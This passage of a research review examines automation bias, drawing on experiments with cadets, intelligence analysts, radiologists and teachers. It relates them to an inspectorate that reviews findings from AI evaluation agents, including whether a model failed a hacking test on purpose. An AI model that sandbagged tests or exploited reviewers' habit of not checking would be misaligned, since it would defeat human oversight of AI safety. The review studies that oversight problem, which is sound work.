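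In the same analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the case that knowledge of AI brings calibration. Something about West Point may protect cadets from this error, but it could be general military training, the academy's selection of students, or the kind of cadet who volunteers for a survey for a small course bonus (fewer than half of those invited took part).

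The comparison has other weak points. The public answered in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools in those years. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 57% female, while the cadets were 28% female.

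Even a perfect comparison would not show that the cadets were fully calibrated. The researchers made half the advice wrong for both the tested and untested aids, so cadets who trusted the tested aid more were responding to a description that had no bearing on its accuracy. Outside an experiment, that habit is sensible because a record of testing is usually some evidence of reliability. Such a record would help an inspector decide how far to trust evaluation agents in general, but not which of their forty flags to strike out.

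The cadets also switched about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an AI (6.5%), so whatever protects them seems to apply to advice of any kind. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants never had to notice something the aid had failed to report.

### Evidence on intelligence analysts

A cadet sorting pictures of aircraft in ten seconds is doing a very different task from a professional analyst weighing conflicting reports. There is very little evidence on working analysts, and most of it does not measure how often they accept a machine's errors.

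The closest thing to a direct test is *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), by a researcher at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Hood recruited 75 imagery analysts, 47 of whom finished the experiment. They had about eight years' experience on average. They were asked to count four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, each shown with a count presented as an AI's. Hood had in fact drawn these counts at random from a range centred on the right answer, so any of them could be well off.

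Some analysts saw a single number, while others saw output from six supposed models and had to decide which fitted best. The second group counted more accurately, but their answers were no closer to the AI's numbers. Analysts who had seen a single number tended to report afterwards that they had relied on the AI more, although their answers showed no such difference. This mismatch between reported and actual reliance was clearer in a second experiment, in which 124 current and former editors and business analysts from the agency looked for mistakes in text. An inspectorate should therefore not rely on its reviewers' own accounts of how much they depend on a machine.

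Hood's results don't show whether the analysts were calibrated, because everyone saw machine output and nobody counted the cars without it. The monograph also reports that "experts" are less swayed by changes in how advice looks. That finding comes from online workers who judged film posters after a quiz designed to make some of them feel like experts, so it is weak evidence about trained analysts.

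*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Germany with 29 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and picked out names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts set the standard by doing the same work with no time limit, taking almost four hours on average.

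Soldiers with the AI scored higher overall and gave probability estimates closer to the experts'. The gain came mainly from questions with short factual answers, and there was no significant difference on questions that called for an argument. The AI search also made errors that a reviewer needs to catch. It gave wrong answers to both questions where the right answer was "none" or "nothing", such as which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed the attack.

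The paper doesn't report how many soldiers accepted those answers. But the AI group outscored the other group on every question except one, so it must have done better on at least one of the two trick questions, despite the machine's wrong answer. This mildly supports the calibration view. However, the soldiers with a keyword search may simply have run short of time, and with 14 people in a group, one or two could decide the result.

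Researchers have also studied trust instead of errors. In an experiment reported in *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance*, Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) gave 458 people three simulated intelligence tasks with an automated aid that annotated the text. People who trusted the aid more performed better. This is to be expected if the aid was useful, and it is little evidence of what they would have done with a bad one. The abstract does not describe the participants as analysts.

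A follow-up involving three of the same researchers had less reassuring results. Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues (2019), in *Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems*, asked online workers to work out who was planning an attack, on what target, where and when. In the first experiment, with 100 workers, software that marked up names and events made them slower and less accurate. In the second, with 200, the researchers wrote the best markup they could by hand, and it made no measurable difference to accuracy. Most workers still preferred to have it. Workers who trusted automation more tended to like the markup more, but their trust was almost unrelated to their accuracy. The researchers warn that intelligence analysts may behave differently from online workers.

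In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) studied intelligence professionals by collecting accounts of specific incidents that involved trust in an AI tool. Such accounts can show what makes people trust a system, but not how often that trust is misplaced. In a 2020 review, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found no agreed theory of trust in analytic software for national security and no established way to run experiments on it. Experiments with document classifiers at Sandia and with expert and novice image searchers, described in later sections, add a little more evidence.

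Some people in the intelligence profession argue that language models pose a problem that none of these experiments captures. A model can suggest how to frame a question and which explanations to consider before the analyst has formed a view, and its fluent prose can make a weak assessment sound authoritative. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the aircraft task is limited in this way, because every cadet had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. The cadets therefore had their own answers to defend when the machine was wrong, while an inspector who begins by reading the evaluation agents' report does not.

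## The view that the conditions of review decide: workload and the effort of checking

The third view is that reviewers let errors through mainly because of the effort of checking. An inspector will catch most of the errors in a single file if every finding links to the right page of the transcript, but will sign more files unread when there are six to review and the transcripts are in a separate archive. On this view, expertise matters mostly because it makes a check quicker and more likely to succeed.

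Two earlier results fit this view better than they fit its rivals. The students in Skitka's study followed an aid even though they underrated its reliability, which makes sense if watching the gauges took effort. Experienced pilots checked carefully when they had time and could see that two indicators disagreed.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose that a machine finding has a probability p of being wrong, that passing a wrong finding costs the reviewer L, and that a check costs c and always exposes an error. The reviewer gains from checking when

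p × L > c.

Suppose a reviewer loses 10 points for checking a finding and 100 for passing an error. If the machine gets 20% of its findings wrong, skipping a check loses the reviewer 20 points on average, so it is better to check. At a 5% error rate, skipping loses only 5 points on average, and a sensible reviewer accepts the finding without checking it. That reviewer will pass every error the machine makes, an over-acceptance rate of 100%, without being inattentive or trusting the machine too much.

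Even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking every finding, checking some of them can be worthwhile. Suppose that 80 of 100 findings are routine, with a 2% chance of error, and the other 20 look odd, with a 17% chance. The average is still 5%. Checking all 100 would cost 1,000 and save 500, but checking only the odd ones would cost 200 and save 340. Skilled reviewers have an advantage here because they are better at telling which findings look odd.

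Checks can also fail to expose an error. If a check succeeds only with probability q, the condition becomes p × q × L > c. In the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. With a q of 0.31 and the same invented values for L and c, checking becomes worthwhile only when about a third of the findings are wrong. Reviewers therefore have less reason to check for such errors and are likely to miss them even if they do.

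### When the institution has more to lose

The reviewer rarely bears the full loss from an error that passes review. If an inspectorate clears a dangerous model, the inspectorate's reputation suffers and people may get hurt, while the inspector who signed risks a reprimand, and only if somebody discovers the error. Suppose a passed error causes the institution a loss of 1,000, and a reprimand would be an equal loss to the inspector. If only one passed error in ten comes to light, the inspector's expected loss from each is 100.

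| Chance that a finding is wrong | Inspector's expected loss from skipping a check | Institution's expected loss | Who gains from a check that costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 200 | Both |
| 5% | 5 | 50 | Institution only |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 | Neither |

Between error rates of 1% and 10%, the inspectorate wants checks that a sensible inspector will skip. At 5%, an inspector who checks none of 100 findings saves 1,000 in effort, while the inspectorate loses 5,000. Inspectors with more expertise would also skip the checks unless they could check faster. At that error rate, the inspectorate could make checking worthwhile for the inspector by raising the chance of discovering a missed error above one in five, for instance by planting errors, or by cutting the effort of a check to less than half.

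All this assumes that people respond to costs and rewards roughly as the rule prescribes. The evidence on that is mixed.

### Effort and pay

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best support for this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh effort against reward when choosing whether to do a task alone, check the machine's answer or accept it unchecked. In their example, few people send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would matter too much.

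In five studies with 731 participants in all, people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In one study, with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned them more money. In other studies the AI also explained its answers, and people accepted fewer wrong ones when the explanation was easier to check. In the last study, with 76 participants, people placed a higher monetary value on an explanation if it was easy to understand or if the maze was hard.

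Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that in many earlier experiments, checking the machine took about as much work as doing the task from scratch. For example, checking an AI's written explanation of its answer to a reading question takes about as much reading as answering the question yourself, so it isn't surprising if people often skip the check.

Mazes are a favorable test of the theory, however, because anyone can verify a route by tracing it, so effort is almost the only obstacle to checking. An inspector judging whether a model failed a hacking test on purpose may put in the effort and still not know.

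That difference may help explain why Beck and colleagues found that pay had no meaningful effect on any measure of performance. They offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence, on top of a flat payment of £1.95 for work that included about nine minutes on the tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best on a hard task. Either explanation fits the rule, since a bonus achieves little if it barely raises L or if q is low. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the maze result, but it does suggest that an inspectorate can't rely on modest bonuses.

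Their test of effort gave a clearer result. Half of the participants could reject a suggested figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics and time on the task. In the abstract of the final version, published in 2026, Beck and colleagues reported that these participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but not that they also rejected fewer correct ones.

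Having to type a correction made errors more laborious to report, but no harder to find. In signal detection terms, participants became more inclined to accept figures, but there is no clear sign that they became worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. The requirement may even have prevented some mistakes, because a participant who was about to reject a correct figure had to look for a replacement and might have found the same number again.

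Many institutions have a similar imbalance. An inspector can approve a proposed conclusion with a signature but may have to write several pages to reject it. Where this is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the machine's output and another correct whatever the first group rejects. Their results suggest that this would catch more wrong findings but also reject more correct ones, a trade-off that an inspectorate may well find acceptable.

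Another result from Beck and colleagues fits the rule less well. A reviewer who weighs the chance of an error should check more after seeing the machine fail. The researchers made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, but this had no measurable effect on how participants handled the next seven. Perhaps participants didn't notice the early errors, or were checking every table anyway. They spent about as long on tables with a wrong suggestion (54 seconds) as on tables with a correct one (55 seconds).

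### One task or several

The classic evidence on workload comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), an experiment in which 40 people flew a simple computer simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored the aircraft's gauges for faults. The software missed some faults, which participants were supposed to catch.

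The software was equally reliable throughout for some participants, and for others it alternated between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the faults the software missed. But when participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught these faults very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So competing tasks seem to have been necessary for complacency in this setting, as the 2010 attention model would predict.

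An earlier account, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on what seems to be the multi-task part of this work. The participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43, whom the researchers don't describe as pilots. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and the software caught 14 at its high setting and nine at its low one. After the fourth block, people whose software alternated between the settings were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose software stayed at one setting still caught few of them.

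Several results fit poorly with the idea that participants were sensibly saving effort. Among those with constant reliability, people whose software left them seven faults per block did no better than people whose software left them two, although they had much more to gain from looking. With 24 people spread over four schedules, though, the study could easily have been too small to detect a difference. The people with alternating reliability watched the gauges more closely, yet did just as well at steering and managing fuel. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, leaving participants to catch every fault. Those used to constant reliability improved but still did not catch up with the others, which looks more like habit than a decision to save effort.

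Part of the gap between the groups could reflect sensible sampling. When a machine's reliability keeps changing, what a person learned about it ten minutes ago may no longer be true, so it makes sense to keep checking. Another check is less informative when reliability has been steady for an hour, so the first group may have had some reason to check less often.

A separate experiment in the same 1992 report tested lighter workloads more directly. Twenty-four young adults did all three tasks by hand, except that for most of them software took over one task in some of the ten-minute blocks. When it took over the steering or the fuel, people responded faster to faults on the gauges. Their accuracy also improved, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the gain faded with practice.

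### When a single task is still too much

Many machine findings take far longer to verify than a gauge reading, which takes a second, and for these a lighter workload may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies to test the prevailing view that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. Although the review appeared in a medical informatics journal, only six of the studies came from health care. Lyell and Coiera included only studies whose participants could have verified the machine's output and done the task by hand, and they rated how complex the verification was.

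Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too. These were typically diagnostic rather than monitoring tasks, with output that was complex to verify. They conclude that the bias depends on total mental load, whether it comes from juggling several tasks or from one demanding check.

This reading is plausible, but a comparison across studies can't establish it. Tasks with complex verification also tend to be difficult without a machine, and few of the studies statistically compared their error rates with those in a control condition. Some errors that look like automation bias may come from the difficulty of the task itself, as with the accounting errors in the greenhouse-gas experiment.

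In a controlled experiment from the same year, however, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor more complex prescribing tasks affected how often participants made automation bias errors, although the researchers had expected both to matter. Task complexity isn't quite the same as the effort of verifying one alert, so the result doesn't refute Lyell and Coiera. But it is a reason not to assume that reducing interruptions will get reviewers to check again.

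A lighter workload seems to restore checking when reviewers can spot the error at a glance, but there is little evidence that it does so when verification is most of the work. An inspector with a single file of forty long transcripts has no second task competing for attention, but each transcript may still take an hour to read. A lighter caseload would give that inspector more time, but each check would take just as long.

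### Time pressure

Of these researchers, only Rosbach and colleagues clearly tested experts on their own kind of work. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They assessed 20 images in two rounds, one with the AI's estimates and one without, and in each round they assessed half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

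Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. Wrong advice moved a correct first estimate to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 aided assessments, the rate of about 7% that they report. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the first estimate was already wrong, so wrong advice must have overturned a larger share of the correct estimates it contradicted. Right advice corrected a wrong first estimate in another 29 assessments.

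The countdown made no difference to how often experts abandoned a correct answer after seeing the machine's. This happened in 19 of the 280 hurried assessments and 19 of the 280 unhurried ones, so letting experts take as long as they liked did not prevent it. The hurried reversals missed the true value by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 for the unhurried ones, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases on each side and a very wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

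Their firmer result concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. They measured how far each expert's estimate moved between the first round and the second:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

A score of 0 means the expert kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. For example, an expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 32% would score 0.6. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

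Some of that rise may not reflect reliance on the AI. An expert who ignored the AI but happened to answer 23% the second time would still score 0.15, and hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next. But if the experts did rely on the AI more, they had good reason to. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3 without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the average error by about 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 with it, although the difference between those two gains was not statistically significant. People who know that haste has made their own judgement worse should give more weight to an AI that the time limit doesn't affect.

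Earlier studies conflict on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2008 work by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and 2022 work by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. On anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which a time limit made people stay closer to an AI's prediction of students' grades, and another, on consumer prices, in which time pressure had no significant effect.

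The effort of checking may explain part of the conflict. A deadline makes checking harder to fit in, which favours accepting the machine's answer. But reading and interpreting that answer also takes time, so people who can judge the case faster by themselves may ignore the machine when they face a deadline. If so, time pressure should increase the influence of a one-word verdict and reduce that of a long report. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

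A countdown also simulates most professional deadlines poorly. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a timer. People with a heavy caseload can choose how to divide their time, for example by rushing ten cases to spend an hour on a suspicious one. An inspector would face that kind of pressure, but the ten-second experiment can't measure how well people divide their time under it.

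### Saved effort or lost attention

A reviewer who skips a check to save effort will pass the same errors as one whose attention has drifted. To tell them apart, an experiment would need to control the penalties for checking and for passing errors, and record what reviewers check. Researchers could give professional reviewers machine findings, put the evidence for each behind a button, and log what they open and for how long. They would tell reviewers the machine's error rate for each batch, and deduct 10 points for each check and 100 for each error passed. Another group would judge the same cases without the machine, to show how many errors come from difficulty alone.

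At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who is saving effort should check very little. Halfway through the study, the researchers could announce that reviewers will now lose 400 points for each error they pass. Skipping a check would then lose 20 points on average, twice as many as checking does, so a reviewer who is saving effort should start opening the evidence at once. If attention is the problem, the announcement should have only a weak or brief effect.

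Another group would work for two hours with no change in the error rate or the points. Less checking over time would suggest a lapse, but it could also mean that each check takes more effort when people are tired, which the rule allows for. The researchers could separate the two by asking participants every 20 minutes how many points they would want for one more check. If that number stays the same while participants check less, rising effort can't explain the decline.

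The experiment should also repeat the comparison between constant and alternating reliability. Participants would know each batch's error rate in advance, so they would no longer need to check to learn it. If people using a machine with constant reliability still checked less than people using one with alternating reliability, in batches with the same announced error rate, sensible sampling could not explain the difference.

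At the end, participants would list the findings they had checked, and the researchers would compare the lists with the log. People who skipped a check on purpose should know they skipped it, but those whose attention lapsed might sincerely report having looked, like the pilots who remembered warning signs that the simulator never showed.

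## Whether experience protects reviewers: evidence from radiology and grading

Experience is the first point on which the three views clearly disagree. If experts stop checking because the machine is usually right, veterans should accept about as many of its errors as beginners do, and possibly more. If trained experts calibrate their trust in the machine, veterans should accept far fewer. If the effort of checking matters most, experience should help mainly with errors that veterans can spot quickly. Radiology offers the best comparison, because researchers have shown the same images and the same wrong advice to radiologists with months of practice and to others with many years.

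### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group of radiologists.

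| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | about 11 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

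The experiment had no unaided arm, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the help readers got from right advice and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Suppose, with invented figures, that the very experienced readers would have scored 65% on either set alone and the beginners 45%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered the very experienced readers' scores by about 20 points and the beginners' by about 25, instead of the 37 and 60 in the table. In that case, experience would have reduced the harm by only about 5 points, even though it raised unaided scores by 20.

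In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. That seems too generous because the study had no baseline, although Sánchez does warn against applying its figures to routine screening.

The table is more informative about discrimination, the ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. All three groups disagreed with about one in five correct suggestions, so the very experienced readers were no more suspicious of the machine in general than the beginners. The beginners erred on 80% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. If most of those errors matched the suggestion, the beginners accepted wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones, so their d′ was close to zero. The very experienced readers had a d′ of at least 0.8.

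The beginners may also have had good reason to follow the AI, since they rated its accuracy well above their own skill. On a ten-point scale, their median ratings were nine for the AI and two for themselves.

### False flags and missed cancers

Studies that also test reviewers without machine help suggest that the value of experience depends on the kind of error the machine makes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software falsely flagged an aneurysm in ten of the scans.

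Without the software, the three inexperienced readers were certain that the vessel was normal in 63% of their readings. When the software falsely flagged the vessel, that fell to 23%. Three board-certified neuroradiologists were certain in 63% of readings with or without the false flag. The inexperienced readers also gained the most when the software was right. Their detection of real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, while the specialists were already finding nearly all of them. This supports the view that experts calibrate their reliance on software, although the specialists' result comes from only 30 readings by three people.

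Two of the nine radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A reviewer in that position can make a commission error without trusting the machine.

Experts did much worse on cancers that the software missed. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with commercial AI software. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images when using the software, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

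This is the best evidence that long experience doesn't prevent omission errors. But the readers also did better with the software on normal mammograms that it had falsely flagged. They correctly cleared 21% of these without the software and 39% with it. A false flag should make a biased reader call back more women for tests. Perhaps the software's suspicion scores reassured these readers. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three spots on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that image without the software, and only two did with it.

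The readers may also have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The design can't rule this out because everyone read without the software first. This shift could explain part of the 32-point loss, but probably not all of it.

An older result points the same way. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The software raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. It can hurt the best readers most because, working alone, they find cancers that it misses. However,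 if the researchers selected these six by their unaided scores on the same images, those scores would partly reflect luck, and some of the drop would be expected even without the software.

The difference between false flags and missed cases makes sense if effort matters most. A specialist can dismiss a flag in seconds but must search the whole image to find a cancer that the software missed. Similarly, Skitka's lesson on automation bias reduced only the students' commission errors.

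Other comparisons of experience are small and mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a 2026 experiment in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When wrong AI advice appeared before they made their own decision, the two least experienced followed it in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%) and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. In a 2025 experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. A 2023 pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that errors did not differ significantly by experience with mammograms or with AI.

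### What happened in screening programmes

According to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for breast imaging in 1998, Medicare began covering it in 2001, and clinics came to use it on a large majority of screening mammograms.

Fenton and colleagues compared mammogram screening from 1998 to 2002 at 43 US facilities, seven of which used computer-aided detection software. *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, in Contemporary OB/GYN, reports that with the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the rate of cancer detection stayed the same. The drop in specificity means about 300 more false alarms for every 10,000 women without cancer.

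This looks like commission error on a large scale, with radiologists acting on marks they should have dismissed. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and facilities that bought the software early may have differed in other ways. Filippo Pesapane, the breast radiologist who led the Milan experiment, notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women also failed to find the expected benefit. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he blames both the software and the way radiologists read alongside it.

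Screening with current AI has gone much better. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez brings together the results from its three main papers:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
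| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. The second row is especially useful because cancers that appear between rounds include those that the readers missed. Cancers between rounds were no more common with AI, within the trial's preset margin. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

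Smaller studies also suggest that AI can help. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women. With AI, they were more accurate and spent more time on the regions that contained real lesions. Pesapane also cites a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

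### How harm and benefit fit together

Laboratory experiments contain far more machine errors than screening does. Let m be the share of cancers that the machine misses, L the sensitivity that readers lose on those cancers, and g the sensitivity they gain on the cancers it finds. The change in overall sensitivity is

(1 − m) × g − m × L.

The software missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' set, and readers lost 32 points on them. To offset that loss, readers would need to gain about 17 points on the other cancers. If the software missed only 10% (an invented figure), a gain of 3.6 points would be enough.

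So a screening programme can improve while its readers remain bad at catching cancers the AI misses. If readers lost 32 points on one cancer in ten and gained 11 on the other nine, the programme would still gain about seven points overall, as in MASAI. MASAI doesn't show whether this happened, because it compared two ways of organising screening. To find out, the researchers would have to separate out the cancers that the AI missed and compare how many of them readers caught with and without it.

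Readers may also lose more or less than 32 points when misses are rare, which the next section covers. Sánchez suggests that the results in screening were also good because a flag on a particular spot is easy to check. That fits the evidence on false flags, but nobody has tested directly whether it explains the trial results.

The average is a reasonable measure for a screening programme, since a cancer that the AI finds counts as much as one that it misses. A good average would be less useful to an inspectorate if its evaluation agents tended to miss the declared models with hidden problems.

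### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

Radiologists interpret difficult images, so their errors can reflect both deference to the machine and uncertainty about the image. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of the uncertainty. They recruited 1,339 Greek teachers, who had taught for about 20 years on average. Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other, one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal either to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

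When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for subject, region and teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, which made the remaining unfairness 22% larger with the AI label. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjustment usually changes little in a large randomised experiment, so the true effect could well be smaller than 22%.

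When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be as large as when the proposal was too harsh, but a test combining the two versions found a significant difference between them.

The label also seems to matter less than the proposal itself. Under either label, teachers left roughly half or more of the three-point error in place, although they could work out the fair mark from the list in front of them. No group marked the exercise without a proposal, so some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement about fair marking.

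The label's effect did not differ significantly with years of teaching. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these subgroups, since some of the differences could be due to chance. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The researchers attribute most of the label's effect to perceived ability, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh. These results are hard to reconcile, and the teachers rated ability only after marking the exercise.

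### The label in medicine

Earlier medical work found no such effect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a written diagnosis, and two of the eight were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but the label did not significantly affect either group's diagnostic accuracy.

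Gaube and colleagues also reported that 28% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. If each radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would fail both times by chance and another quarter would succeed both times. The actual shares were 27.5% and 28.3%. The data therefore give little reason to think that some radiologists are especially susceptible, so it isn't surprising that no personal characteristic predicted susceptibility.

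The same figures imply a more informative gap between specialties, with radiologists getting about 50% of the wrong-advice cases right and the other physicians about 38%. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the gap may exist only because radiologists are better at reading them.

In a third experiment, the AI label reduced deference. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when the result came from an AI than when an equally accurate result came from a dipstick, a test they use routinely. About a third largely ignored the AI.

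These results don't support a general tendency to obey machines. One difference between the studies is what the AI label was compared with: a fellow teacher in Greece, an experienced radiologist in the X-ray study, and a familiar test in Denmark. The cadets at West Point also switched about equally often after advice from an AI and from a human analyst. Hiding that a finding came from a machine probably wouldn't make an inspectorate's staff much more careful.

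### When deferring is right

Someone might object that following the machine is a mistake only if the reviewer knows better. This is a serious objection in light of the diagnosis study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and web searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the figures were 80% and 47%.

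If the system and the physician make errors independently on the hard cases, the system is right and the physician wrong in 53% of them, and the reverse is true in 6%. A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would therefore reject nearly nine correct diagnoses for each error corrected. The physicians were generalists, whereas such cases normally go to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Still, a generalist who has only these facts should defer to the system.

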